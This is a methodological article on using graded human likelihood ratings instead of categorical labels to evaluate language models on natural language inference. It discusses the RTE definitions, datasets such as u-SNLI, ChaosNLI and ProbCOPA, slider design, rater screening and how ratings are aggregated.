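# Graded human likelihood ratings versus categorical labels in evaluating language models on inference

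## What inference benchmarks ask, and what a likelihood rating records

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one short text, the hypothesis, holds assuming another, the premise, is true. For example, if the premise is "Three dogs on a sidewalk", then there is more than one dog. If the premise describes a rally car taking a slippery turn in a race, then the car is not standing at a traffic light. Both examples come from the 2015 Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which pairs image captions as premises with hypotheses that crowdworkers wrote. Researchers use collections like SNLI to benchmark language models. They have people judge the pairs and count how often a model's judgments match.

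In most of these benchmarks, annotators choose one of three labels. Entailment means that the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction means that the premise rules it out, and neutral means neither. Other benchmarks have only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so contradicted and unsupported hypotheses get the same label. A label chosen from a fixed set is called a forced-choice label. Usually a handful of people label each item, and the label most of them chose, called the majority label, becomes the only correct answer.

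An annotator can also give a likelihood rating, a number from, say, 0 to 100 for how likely the hypothesis is given the premise. The rating is partly a finer measure of what categorical labels measure, because the usual definition of the task has included probability almost from the start.

### The probability inside the definition

In formal semantics, a premise entails a hypothesis only if the hypothesis is true in every possible world in which the premise is true. Few of the conclusions people draw from a newspaper meet this standard. The organisers of the first Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenge, a 2005 competition for inference programs, wanted a test better suited to search engines and question-answering systems. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) therefore counts a premise as entailing a hypothesis if people who read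 the premise would usually conclude that the hypothesis is "most likely true". The definition assumes that readers have an ordinary command of the language and ordinary background knowledge. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* still used this wording.

The words "most likely" were added late. The April 2005 version, printed in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop* (2005), required only that people could infer the hypothesis from the meaning of the premise. But the organisers already had annotators mark very probable inferences as True. In one example, the premise reports a shootout in May 1993 that killed a Mexican cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The organisers kept the label True while conceding that he could have been badly wounded and died of his wounds in 1994.

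An RTE label is a likelihood judgment with a cut-off that nobody specified. The organisers tried to keep borderline items out by steering annotators away from examples where the inference had some probability, but not clearly a very high one. Two judges then agreed on roughly 80% of the pairs, and the organisers discarded the rest. One of them removed a further 13% of the original pairs as possibly controversial, bringing the total discarded to about a third. When some of the competing teams relabelled parts of the remaining data, they matched the official labels 91% to 96% of the time. That agreement is less impressive because the filtering had already removed the pairs people were most likely to dispute.

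A sharper cut-off might not have helped. In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues give the premise that John entered a million-ticket raffle and the hypothesis that he lost. With one winning ticket and one entry, the chance that he lost is 999,999 in a million, surely higher than the chance that the cardinal died within the year. They argue that the premise still does not entail the hypothesis, since somebody wins and nothing in the text suggests it isn't John. They propose taking probability out of the definition again and asking whether a typical reader would be justified in inferring the hypothesis outright, rather than inferring that it is probable. If they are right, entailment is not simply the top band of the likelihood scale, and an evaluator cannot recover the labels from ratings by drawing a line at 90 or at 99. Korman and colleagues argue from cases and did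 not poll anyone, so their paper does not show whether untrained annotators share the raffle intuition.

### Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch against Manning

The looseness of the RTE definition drew an objection within months. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, accepted the aim of testing language understanding apart from knowledge of the world, but thought the organisers had not said where one ends and the other begins. They proposed to count only what the author of a text can be held to:

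- Entailments, which follow from what the words mean. If Bill murdered John, Bill killed John.
- Conventional implicatures, to which a writer is committed without asserting them. "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right" still commits the writer to Bush's having been right.
- Conversational implicatures, which rest on the assumption that a cooperative writer tells what she knows. "Some soldiers were killed" suggests that not all were, though the writer can take the suggestion back in the next sentence.

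To these they would add a modest stock of shared, static facts, such as Baghdad's being in Iraq.

Several RTE items looked wrong to them by that standard. The annotators had marked "Hippopotamus attacks human" as following from a sentence about hippos often coming into conflict with people, although many conflicts are not attacks. They accepted that a report of female employees suing Wal-Mart over management jobs implied that the company was being sued for sexual discrimination, which takes some legal knowledge to infer. The annotators were also inconsistent about background knowledge, allowing the knowledge that BSE stands for a cattle disease but not that "Teen Spirit" is short for the title of a Nirvana song.

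Christopher Manning of Stanford replied in a 2006 manuscript whose subtitle begins "It's hard to circumscribe, but you know it when you see it". Pavlick and Kwiatkowski report in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* that Manning opposed prescribing which inferences a text licenses. They say he wanted the annotation task to feel natural to people without training, and programs to model the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. The abstract of Manning's April 2006 talk in Stanford's *Broad Area Colloquium For AI-Geometry-Graphics-Robotics-Vision* describes the goal as drawing conclusions "as a human would", with whatever common sense that takes. In its example, someone who reads that Romano Prodi met George Bush to discuss abolishing farming subsidies in Europe and the US should conclude that the two have met and that the US has farming subsidies.

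Zaenen and colleagues could accept both conclusions, the first as an entailment and the second as a conventional implicature. They disagreed with Manning about whether a linguist with a taxonomy or an ordinary reader should decide the harder cases. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski write that the field never formally settled this question but moved toward Manning's position, as the large datasets that followed favoured natural inferences over rigorous guidelines. There is evidence that readers behave as Manning supposed. De Marneffe, Manning and Potts found in *Did It Happen?* that context and world knowledge significantly affect whether readers take an event in a text to have happened. This leaves open whether a benchmark should reward a program for doing the same.

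Likelihood ratings partly ease the dispute, because a rater can give the hippo item a 75 instead of ruling it in or out. But they leave open the question Zaenen and colleagues raised. The same rating of 75 could come from knowing a good deal about hippos or from reading "conflict" loosely.

### The scale and the number of raters are separate choices

How much a category can swallow is plain from Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, who had crowdworkers give probabilities for part of SNLI and named the result u-SNLI. One premise is "A man is singing into a microphone." Five hypotheses go with it, all of them neutral in SNLI:

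| Hypothesis | Probability in u-SNLI |
|---|---|
| A man performs a song. | 95% |
| A man is performing on stage. | 84% |
| A male performer is singing a special and meaningful song. | 15% |
| A man performing in a bar. | 14% |
| A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. | 0.6% |

A model that treats all five alike is scored as fully correct under the SNLI labels. The labels also don't always follow the order of the probabilities. For a premise in which a wrestler in red cries and one in blue celebrates, SNLI labels "The wrestler in blue is undefeated" a contradiction. Its u-SNLI value is 50%, far above that of the hypothesis about the national anthem, which SNLI labels neutral.

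That 50%, however, is an average over two or three people. They may all have thought it a toss-up, or one may have been sure the wrestler in blue was undefeated while another was sure of the opposite. With so few raters, and only their average as the target, we can't tell which. Telling these cases apart requires more raters rather than a finer scale.

More people are no substitute for a finer scale either. ChaosNLI, a later relabelling of existing inference items, gathered a great many judgments for each item but kept the categories. If every one of its annotators had picked neutral for the singer on stage and for the singer in the stadium, the two items would still look identical. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, changed both things at once in their dataset ProbCOPA, with a numerical scale and a median of 28 raters per item.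 The four datasets fill a two-by-two table:

| | Few people per item | Many people per item |
|---|---|---|
| Category | SNLI: one to five people pick one of three labels | ChaosNLI: 100 people each pick a label |
| Number | u-SNLI: two or three people give a probability, which Chen and colleagues average | ProbCOPA: 25 to 30 people each give a rating from 0 to 100 |

In the literature, the choice to record graded judgments is easily confused with the choice to record disagreement, because papers that argue for either tend to open with the same complaint about single labels. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who collected 50 ratings per item on a slider, separate the two. They think inference is a matter of degree, but say this is independent of their own question, which is whether people share one way of resolving uncertainty. People could all hold the same graded view, or they could hold all-or-nothing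 views that conflict. Chen and colleagues also note that their concern with uncertainty differs from Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's concern with disagreement.

The rows of the table are not sharply divided. For example, the inference dataset JOCI uses a five-point scale from "impossible" to "very likely", which can be treated as either a coarse numerical rating or a fine-grained set of categories.

### Three quantities that a single number can blur

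A likelihood rating records how likely a person thinks a hypothesis is, given a premise. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, the premise is that there was an accident on the highway, and the hypothesis is that traffic was worse than usual. One reader rates the hypothesis at 85, because accidents usually slow traffic but drivers may have heard the news and stayed away.

An individual rating does not show how much people differ. Suppose the ratings for the highway item run from 60 to 95. That range may reflect a mix of different experience of highways, different readings of the sentence, and careless clicking. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) sorts the causes of disagreement into uncertainty about what the sentences mean, guidelines that leave too much open, and annotator behaviour. Implicatures can create uncertainty about meaning. When told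 that most of the passengers in a crash survived, one reader infers that some died, because otherwise the writer would have written "all". A more literal reader concludes that the text leaves open whether anyone died. Both understand English well, but their ratings may be far apart.

People can also give the same likelihood rating while differing in how sure they are of it. Someone who knows that Ann holds one of the two tickets in a raffle will put her chance of winning at 50 and stick to it. Someone who has no idea whether a stranger owns a bicycle may also answer 50, but would drop to 20 on hearing that the stranger lives on a motorway.

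Instructions to raters can make their ratings harder to interpret. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed their raters an example with a premise about a woman on a beach and the hypothesis that she has brown hair. They set the slider at the centre because the premise gives no information about her hair. The centre of their scale therefore marks a lack of information. On a probability scale it would mean an even chance, and a rater who believes that a third of women have brown hair should answer 33%.

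To measure how sure a person is of their own rating, a researcher would have to ask separately, for instance with a second slider or by requesting a range instead of a point. In the procedure that Kamath and colleagues describe, each person returns one number per item. In the first RTE challenge, competing programs could attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each answer, while the annotators gave only True or False. The spread of ratings across people cannot substitute for a measure of each person's confidence, because a group can be unsure and still cluster at 50, and people who are very sure can split evenly between high and low ratings.

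A model's output probabilities are ambiguous in the same way. If a model trained on three labels assigns 0.6 to entailment, that figure might be the likelihood of the hypothesis, a forecast that 60% of annotators would choose the label, or the model's confidence in its own classification. An evaluator has to test which of these it resembles. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that the uncertainty in models at the time did not reflect the disagreement among people.

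### A worked example: two crowds with a mean of 60

Suppose 100 people rate one item, and suppose that each of them, faced with a yes/no question instead, would answer "yes" whenever their rating is above 50. Here are four possible crowds:

| Ratings from 100 people | Answer "yes" | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 rate it 60 | 100% | 60 |
| 60 rate it 100, 40 rate it 0 | 60% | 60 |
| 60 rate it 51, 40 rate it 49 | 60% | 50.2 |
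| All 100 rate it 40 | 0% | 40 |

If ratings above 50 count as "yes", crowds with the same mean rating can yield different shares of "yes". A crowd that unanimously gives a rating of 60 has the same mean as one in which 60% of people answer 100 and the rest answer 0, but the first yields 100% "yes" and the second 60%. A crowd with 60% of its ratings just above 50 and the rest just below also yields 60%, although its members agree almost perfectly. If a unanimous crowd moves only from 60 to 40, the share of "yes" falls from 100% to 0%.

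The share of people who answer "yes" only loosely determines the mean rating. If a share *s* answers "yes" and gives ratings above 50 and up to 100, while everyone else gives ratings from 0 to 50, the mean must be above 50*s* and can be as high as 50 + 50*s*. With 60% answering "yes", the mean could be anywhere from just over 30 to 80. Similarly, a mean of 60 is compatible with any "yes" share from 20% (if those people all rate 100 and everyone else rates 50) to 100%.

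The cut-off of 50 was a generous assumption. Under the RTE wording, where the hypothesis must be "most likely true", people might answer "yes" only above 90. The crowd that unanimously rated the item 60 would then give 0% "yes" answers instead of 100%, even though nobody's rating had changed. The split crowd would still give 60%. Using three labels helps somewhat, because the unanimous crowd would presumably all choose neutral while the split crowd would divide between entailment and contradiction. But a crowd that unanimously rated the item 20 might all choose neutral too. The share of people choosing each label can't replace likelihood ratings, because it measures how many people fall on each side of a cut-off.

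Kamath and colleagues found no item in ProbCOPA on which raters closely agreed that the likelihood was middling, so the unanimous 60 is an idealisation. Ratings scattered between 51 and 70 would still yield the same 100% "yes". Raters do split on some items. For some of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's pairs, a model with several clusters of ratings predicted new ratings better than a single bell curve did, but for most pairs the extra clusters made no difference.

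When raters do split, the mean rating cannot represent the distribution. A model that answers 60 scores perfectly against the mean of either crowd at the top of the table. It agrees with everyone in the unanimous crowd, but nobody in the split crowd would give that answer. It is 40 points away from 60 of those raters and 60 points away from the other 40, an average difference of 48 points.

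## Choosing items and collecting likelihood ratings

Whether raters split over an item depends partly on the item and partly on how the researcher designs the slider and instructs them. Three protocols differ in nearly all of these respects. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski told their raters very little. Chen and colleagues, for u-SNLI, built a slider with extra room near 0 and 1. Kamath and colleagues, for ProbCOPA, gave raters practice items and corrected their answers.

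| | Pavlick and Kwiatkowski | u-SNLI | ProbCOPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 100 pairs from each of five inference datasets | 61,597 SNLI pairs, mostly neutral | 210 pairs from 105 COPA items |
| Slider | −50 to 50, numbers hidden | 10,000 steps, converted to a probability | 0 to 100, with a verbal guide |
| Presentation | batches of 20 | five pairs per screen | one pair at a time |
| Preparation | three worked examples | worked examples and a qualification test | five practice items with feedback |
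| Screening | outlier removal afterwards | the qualification test; a third rater if two disagree | five attention checks |
| Scores | standardised for each rater and batch | average of two or three | raw |

### Finding items with a middle

Neutral pairs are the obvious source of graded judgments. The five hypotheses about the man singing into a microphone, for example, had ratings from 0.6% to 95%. To capture this kind of spread, Chen and colleagues took five neutral hypotheses for each of the 7,931 premises in SNLI's training set that had at least five. This gave them 39,655 neutral pairs, compared with 15,862 entailed or contradicted ones. The ratings supported this choice, as Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023) showed in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* when they replotted the u-SNLI data on a linear scale. Neutral pairs covered the whole range, while entailed and contradicted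 pairs clustered at opposite ends.

Nighojkar and colleagues think the neutral label conflates two situations: true neutrals, where the reader finds no strong reason for either entailment or contradiction, and conflicting neutrals, where she finds strong reasons for both. Their example of a conflicting neutral is an SNLI item that depends on which way two embracing people face. They face opposite ways in an ordinary hug, but the same way if one hugs the other from behind. The instructions give annotators little help, describing neutral as "neither" or as something that "might be correct".

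On the linear plot, the neutral ratings cluster near 0 and again near the middle. Nighojkar and colleagues suspect that raters did not know where on the slider to put a neutral item. They may be right, but two of their examples suggest that raters were simply judging probability. In one, a singer in a leather jacket performs on stage, and the hypothesis that the singer is on American Idol gets 0.01. In the other, a small boy plays in a paddling pool, and the hypothesis that he is cooling off in summer gets 0.89. In SNLI, both pairs had four votes for neutral and one for contradiction. Both ratings seem reasonable. Most singers are not on American Idol, and raters who used a probability scale correctly would give a low rating to any neutral hypothesis that adds an unlikely detail, which would produce the cluster near 0. Individual ratings would settle the matter, because confused raters would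 disagree about the same item, with one at 0 and another at 50, but Chen and colleagues released only averages.

An older dataset, JOCI, used automatically generated hypotheses to try to cover the middle of the scale. In *Ordinal Common-sense Inference*, Zhang, Duh and colleagues (2016) argued that people can judge a wide range of inferences but would never think of most of them when asked to write some. They therefore generated hypotheses using a neural network and templates mined from news text. Three workers rated each hypothesis on a five-point scale (impossible, technically possible, plausible, likely, very likely), and the median became the label. Workers marked about a quarter of the hypotheses as incomplete or ungrammatical. Zhang and colleagues also had to ask whether each hypothesis was true "during or shortly after" the premise, since most things are possible eventually in some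 imaginary world. When they had SNLI pairs rated the same way, entailments were mostly rated very likely and neutral pairs mostly plausible. The label "plausible" seems to cover much of the variation that the u-SNLI slider showed.

ProbCOPA gets inferences of intermediate likelihood by adapting a multiple-choice test, COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives). Each of COPA's 1,000 handwritten items has a premise and two alternatives, and the test-taker picks the more plausible one. For the premise "A drought occurred in the region", the alternatives are that the crops perished and that the water became contaminated. COPA was designed so that both alternatives would be at least slightly plausible. Kamath and colleagues drew 105 items from the COPA test set and split each in two, so that the drought appears once with the crops and once with the water. Raters judge how likely each outcome is on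 its own, without comparing it with the other alternative.

Kamath and colleagues left out the other COPA items, which ask for the cause of the premise, citing research showing that people have trouble estimating how likely a cause is. One known error is the inverse fallacy, in which people confuse the probability of a cause given its effect with the probability of the effect given the cause. For example, a burst pipe almost always leaves a lawn wet, though few wet lawns are caused by burst pipes. Someone who gives a burst pipe a rating of 95 as the cause of a wet lawn has probably rated how likely the pipe is to wet the lawn instead, but researchers can't detect this error from the rating alone.

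A smaller problem with asking about effects is that ProbCOPA's raters judge whether the hypothesis is "the effect" of the situation, which is not quite the same as whether it is true. In one item, the premise is that a girl looked pale and the hypothesis is that her father read her a story. If he reads to her every night, the hypothesis is nearly certain but has nothing to do with her looking pale, so a rater could defend a rating of either 95 or 5.

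Rating the options of a multiple-choice question separately can also produce a ranking that disagrees with the original answer key. This rarely happened when JOCI's workers rated COPA effects, where COPA's correct alternative got the higher label in almost every pair. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2024) reports separate ratings for the answers to 250 questions from two such benchmarks. Five people rated each answer on the JOCI scale, and nobody rated two answers to the same question. In 22.4% of the questions, the top-rated answer was not the official one. With five ratings per answer, some of this is noise, but when Palta and colleagues read through the mismatched questions, most turned out to be ambiguous or to have answers that did not fit. Rating the options separately is therefore a decent way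 to find bad items before they enter a benchmark.

Ratings can also cluster at one end of the scale. In *SocialNLI*, Deo, Sanders and Van Durme (2025) had language models write inferences about dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, which people then rated from "0% true" to "100% true". The average rating was 86%. Deo and colleagues expected this because they had curated plausible inferences, but it lets a model achieve a low error by scoring everything near the average. Qwen2.5-32B scored nearly every item this way and had the smallest average error of the six models tested, 0.18 on a scale of 0 to 1, although its scores had practically no correlation with the human ones (−0.03). Pavlick and Kwiatkowski guarded against such clustering by sampling evenly across each dataset's original labels, as far as they could. They also limited every sentence to 20 words to make the raters' task easier.

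### Three sliders

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's raters used a slider without numbers. The instructions asked them to assume that the first sentence was true, described a real scenario or expressed an opinion, and to judge how likely the second was to do the same. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately kept the instructions brief because they were studying what people infer on their own. Three examples followed, all about the woman on a beach. The slider was at the far right for "The woman is outside", at the far left for "The woman is in her living room", and in the centre for the hypothesis about her hair.

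Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's ratings clustered at the only three positions on the scale where their raters had seen examples. Kamath and colleagues point out that hardly any of those ratings lie between the three peaks, while many of their own do, and they attribute the difference to better items. But ProbCOPA changed both the items and the instructions, so we can't tell from this comparison which change produced the intermediate ratings. Having people rate the older pairs under the newer instructions would help separate the two effects.

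The layout of u-SNLI, with five pairs to a screen, comes from EASL (Efficient Annotation of Scalar Labels), a method that Sakaguchi and Van Durme introduced in *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support* (2018). They worried that people have no ready-made scale for many tasks, such as placing a single tweet between 1 and 100 on a political spectrum, and thought that seeing other items would help. The method works in rounds:

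1. Every item carries two running totals, *a* and *b*. A rating *s* between 0 and 1 adds *s* to *a* and 1 − *s* to *b*.
2. The totals define a beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1. Its peak, (*a* − 1)/(*a* + *b* − 2), is the current estimate, and its variance shows how uncertain the estimate is.
3. The next round starts with the most uncertain items and fills each screen with four others, favouring those with similar estimates.

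If both totals start at 1, the estimate is the average rating. Ratings of 0.9 and 0.7 give *a* = 2.6 and *b* = 1.4, for an estimate of 0.8. Two ratings of 0.5 give *a* = 2 and *b* = 2, as do one rating of 0 and one of 1, so EASL's uncertainty does not reflect disagreement between raters. This is reasonable for a method meant to reach a consensus value cheaply. Sakaguchi and Van Durme tried it on word frequency, political leaning and machine translation, where the goal is consensus, but not on inference. Chen and colleagues kept EASL's screen of five items, told raters to consider the other four when scoring each one, and averaged the scores.

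They did change the scale. Their reason was the certainty effect, a finding of Tversky and Kahneman that people care more about the difference between 0% and 1% than about the one between 50% and 51%. The u-SNLI slider has positions *x* from 0 to 10,000, and a logistic function turns each position into a probability:

f(x) = σ(β(x − 5000)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

One step of the slider changes the probability a lot near 50% and hardly at all near 0 or 100%, so raters can pick very small or very large values precisely. The constant β sets how strongly the ends of the scale are stretched. In pilots, people chose much lower probabilities for some events that were only slightly less likely than even, so Chen and colleagues used one β below 50% and another above.

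They do not report either value, as Nighojkar and colleagues complain, but their examples put a limit on the lower one. A race car sits in the pits, and the hypothesis that it is going fast has a score of 2.88 × 10⁻⁷. The slider cannot go below f(0) = σ(−5000β), so β must be at least about 0.003 in the lower half. With β = 0.003, the positions come out like this:

| Slider position | Probability |
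|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 4.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.25% |
| 2,000 | 0.012% |
| 0 | 0.00003% |

Four-fifths of the slider's lower half covers probabilities under 5%. Raters could see the probability change as they dragged, but it is hard to believe that anyone judged the odds for the race car to be one in 3.5 million. More likely, they pushed the slider to the end.

Because of the stretching, the rule of calling in a third rater when the first two were more than 2,000 steps apart can also miss large disagreements and flag tiny ones. With β = 0.003, ratings at 3,100 and 5,000 mean 0.3% and 50%, but they are only 1,900 steps apart, so no third rater is called. Ratings at 100 and 2,200 both mean less than 0.03%, yet they do bring in a third. Nighojkar and colleagues note that the paper does not specify whether ratings were averaged before or after conversion. For the ratings at 3,100 and 5,000,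 averaging first gives about 5%, and converting first gives about 25%.

*Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of having people rate the sentiment of 100 product reviews, with ten ratings per review for each method. Reliability was measured with the intraclass correlation, which is high when ratings differ because the reviews differ and low when they differ because the raters do. It was 0.74 for both a slider and a seven-point scale, and 0.64 for a blank line that people clicked on. The blank line is meant to fix a known weakness of sliders, that people may not move the handle far enough from where it starts, but it was less reliable than the slider in this test. A slider for rating likelihood rather than sentiment could behave differently.

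### What anchors buy and what they teach

People attach different numbers to words such as "likely", so Kamath and colleagues put a guide under the slider. It labels 51–65 "somewhat likely", 66–84 "likely", 85–94 "highly likely" and 95–99 "almost certain", with matching bands below 50. The values 0, 50 and 100 are labelled "absolutely no chance", "totally even chance" and "absolutely certain".

Each participant then worked through five practice items. In the first, it rained heavily overnight, and the possible effect was that the sidewalk was not fully dry early in the morning. A participant who answered 11 would read that the rating was incorrect, get a short explanation, and have to move the slider to between 66 and 99 before going on. After the practice items, participants read that there were no more right or wrong answers.

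The labels and practice items give raters a common scale. If two raters answer 70, both have at least seen the word "likely" next to that number. The practice items also catch people who have the scale backwards, and they give researchers some reason to take the ratings at face value. An evaluator comparing human ratings with a model's stated probabilities needs a scale like this, because a position on an unnumbered bar can't be read as a probability.

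The practice items may teach raters what to answer. The sidewalk item does not accept 100, so a rater who is sure the ground was still wet has to choose a slightly lower number. Raters are also told to consider other possible effects and that some situations "will favor more uncertain responses", which pushes them away from the ends of the scale. Kamath and colleagues report that human judgments of these inferences are graded, which is less surprising given that the raters had practised giving graded answers. The training is unlikely to fully explain the result, since there were only five practice items and they were easy, but there was no comparison group without training.

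Explanations may also influence raters. *Arguments that Alter Minds*, a 2025 paper that also uses the JOCI scale, had people rate answers with an argument in favour, an argument against, or both, and reports that arguments written by language models sway the ratings. ProbCOPA's feedback contains arguments too (the sidewalk might have dried if it was extremely hot), though only on practice items. It would be safer to practise on coins, dice and raffles, where the right answer can be calculated and raters can learn the scale from the feedback without picking up a view about the world.

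### Removing raters

u-SNLI's qualification test comes close to this. It had three easy pairs with definite probabilities, such as a tossed coin coming up heads, and seven statements from the *Book of Odds*, a collection of everyday probabilities. On an easy pair with correct probability *y*, the answer had to lie within a quarter of the distance from *y* to the nearer end of the scale. For the coin that means between 37.5% and 62.5%. Across the whole test the answers also had to correlate with the correct values. Forty people passed and did all the rating. They were presumably better with probabilities than most, which is good if the aim is a sensible estimate and bad if the aim is to find out how ordinary readers judge.

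Pavlick and Kwiatkowski accepted nearly all workers and filtered the ratings afterwards. For every two workers who had rated the same sentence pairs, they computed the rank correlation between their ratings, which averaged 0.48. They then looked for correlations more than 1.5 times the interquartile range away from the rest. These outliers came from 14 of the 509 workers, whose ratings they deleted. They also removed 37 workers with fewer than 15 usable ratings, because they could not estimate those workers' rating habits. Finally, they dropped any sentence pair with fewer than 15 ratings left, which left 496 of the original 500 pairs.

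Excluding workers because they disagree with others is awkward in a study of disagreement. The fourteen excluded here are too few to matter much, but a stricter cut-off could create consensus where there was none. Attention checks are less likely to do this, because a check with an obvious answer removes careless workers without removing those who read an ambiguous sentence in an unusual way. Kamath and colleagues mixed five checks into each session of up to 30 items and discarded anyone who failed more than one. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) used ten per batch in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, five with an obviously high answer and five with an obviously low one, and excluded people who failed three or more.

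### Standardised or raw scores

Even careful raters use a slider differently. Suppose Ann rates three items 20, 50 and 80, and Ben rates them 40, 50 and 60. A researcher can standardise the ratings by subtracting each rater's own average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation, which gives Ann and Ben identical scores of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. This removes an unwanted difference if Ben just dislikes moving the slider far, but it discards his actual opinion if he thinks that none of the three items is more than somewhat likely.

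Pavlick and Kwiatkowski standardised ratings separately for each rater and each batch of 20 items. They acknowledge that the result depends on what else is in the batch. If a rater gives 95 to 15 items and 5 to the other five, each 95 becomes 0.58. If the next batch has five items at 95 and 15 at 5, each 95 becomes 1.73, even though the rater has used the scale in the same way. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski accepted this because they only compared different people's ratings of the same pair. It is a more serious problem for an evaluator who wants to compare different pairs. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also standardise, but their design partly avoids the problem. They measure how much a follow-up remark weakens an implied meaning, and half the items in every batch contain such a remark, so the batches have roughly the same make-up.

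Kamath and colleagues kept the raw scores. They argue that because their scale stands for likelihood, a person who never goes above 95 has chosen never to call anything certain, and the data should reflect that choice. They add that training and attention checks make it reasonable to trust the numbers. The argument is sound for a scale with anchors, but the example is a poor one because the first practice item had told people that 100 was too high.

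Gantt, Kane and White (2020), in *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects*, plotted how different people had rated the same 20 of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's pairs, and the patterns varied a great deal. They then trained models on two other inference datasets that record who gave each answer. One model adjusted only for how high and how extreme each rater's answers tend to be. Another learned a separate mapping from sentences to ratings for each rater, which could capture differences in interpretation. They scored the models so that 1 is the best any model could do without knowing who the rater is. On slider ratings, with the data split at random, the first model scored 1.53, the second 1.42, and a model that ignored the rater 0.35.

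Gantt and colleagues conclude that the raters differed mainly in how they used the scale. They acknowledge that a different language model might have detected differences in interpretation that theirs missed. Their datasets also use template sentences, such as "Someone knew that something happened", which leave less room for interpretation than a news story. Still, the result supports some correction when the slider has no anchors. Researchers can do this without standardising if they keep the raw ratings and estimate each rater's habits alongside the items, but this works only for raters already in the data. For new raters, the simple adjustment scored 0.20, below the 0.31 of the model that ignored raters.

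Raw scores from an anchored scale are better for a benchmark that compares people's ratings with a model's stated probabilities, because a standardised score of 0.58 does not correspond to any probability. Standardising is defensible when the question is whether people agree about a particular pair. The choice may matter less in practice, since using standardised instead of raw scores made no noticeable difference when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski sorted their ratings into categories to compare them with a model.

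### Would another crowd say the same?

As a check, Kamath and colleagues had two new groups of 30 people rate 30 of their 210 items. The first group followed the original procedure, and its mean ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the original ones. The second group saw a slightly reworded question, closer to the prompt given to language models, and the correlation was 0.97.

These correlations are very high, but a rank correlation only measures the order of the items. If everyone in the new group had answered ten points lower than the original group, it would still have been 1. Kamath and colleagues therefore also compared the rating distributions with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which measure the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and found no significant differences. With about 30 ratings on each side, though, the gap on a single item has to reach roughly 36 percentage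 points to be significant, so the tests could miss moderate shifts. Both new groups also had the same kind of training as the original group, so any bias it introduced would have reappeared in their ratings. The repeat rounds are good evidence that the procedure gives stable averages, but whether a different procedure would give the same averages is an open question.

### What to look for in the data

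Most of the ways in which a collection can go wrong leave traces in the ratings.

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Raters treat the slider as a three-way label | The same person's answers heap at 0, 50 and 100, whatever the item |
| Raters use 50 for "no idea" | A spike at 50 even where the odds are known and far from even, such as one raffle ticket in ten |
| A rater has the scale backwards | Strongly negative correlation with everyone else; obvious items at the wrong end |
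| Raters don't know where "not entailed" goes | Some people put such items near 0 and others near 50, and each person does so consistently |
| Raters leave the handle where it started | A spike at the starting position, with short response times |
| The items are one-sided | Most averages sit near one end, and a constant guess has a small error |
| The sentences are broken | Many ticks for "does not make sense" or, without such a box, a wide and shapeless spread |
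| The practice items have taught an answer | Ratings heap at the limits that the feedback enforced, such as 66 and 99 |
| The batch affects the rating | The same pair gets a different average in different company |

An option for marking senseless items takes little effort to add and can be informative even when nobody uses it. *STRIVE* (2026) offered eight trained annotators a "Cannot Decide" option beside a four-point plausibility scale, and none chose it for any of the 120 sentences. In JOCI, annotators used the equivalent option for a quarter of the machine-made hypotheses. *STRIVE* also had annotators rate how hard each decision was, which helps to distinguish difficult items from careless answers.

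Heaping needs the most care, since honest ratings heap too. For example, everyone should answer 100 when the premise mentions three dogs and the hypothesis says there is more than one. A pile of ratings at 100 across the whole dataset may mean only that it contains many easy items, so it is better to examine each rater's answers to the harder ones. Someone who gives 0, 50 or 100 to nearly all of those is probably sorting items into categories. Rounding to the nearest five is harmless. Outsiders can check this only if the researchers publish every rating with an anonymous code for the rater. In 2020, Gantt and colleagues knew of only two inference datasets that included this information and were large enough to train a model on.

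## Turning many ratings into a target

Suppose one rater gives an item 5 and another gives it 95. Their average is 50, so a benchmark that scores models against averages will give full marks for an answer of 50, although both raters would reject it. Kamath and colleagues raise this objection to u-SNLI, whose values are averages of two or three ratings. On u-SNLI's stretched slider, even a gap this wide might not have triggered a third rating.

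With 30 or 40 ratings for an item, an evaluator can check whether raters fall into separate groups, and can use the mean, the median or the whole distribution of ratings as the target. The best choice depends on how often raters split into such groups and why. Two careful studies seem to disagree about how often this happens.

### Mean and median

Here are three groups of ten raters with the same mean:

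| Ratings | Mean | Median | Average distance from the mean | Average distance from the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66, 68, 69, 70, 70, 70, 71, 71, 72, 73 | 70 | 70 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Eight at 85, two at 10 | 70 | 85 | 24 | 15 |
| Seven at 100, three at 0 | 70 | 100 | 42 | 30 |

The choice between the mean and the median makes no difference for the first group. In the second, two low ratings pull the mean down to a number nobody chose, while the median is the rating most people gave. The median is the better target if the two dissenters misread the sentence, but if they knew something relevant that the others didn't, the mean at least takes some account of it.

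No single number has a smaller average distance from the ratings than the median, but when people split, a few changed ratings can move the median a long way. If three of the seven people who gave 100 in the last group switched to 0, the median would fall from 100 to 0, while the mean would fall only from 70 to 40.

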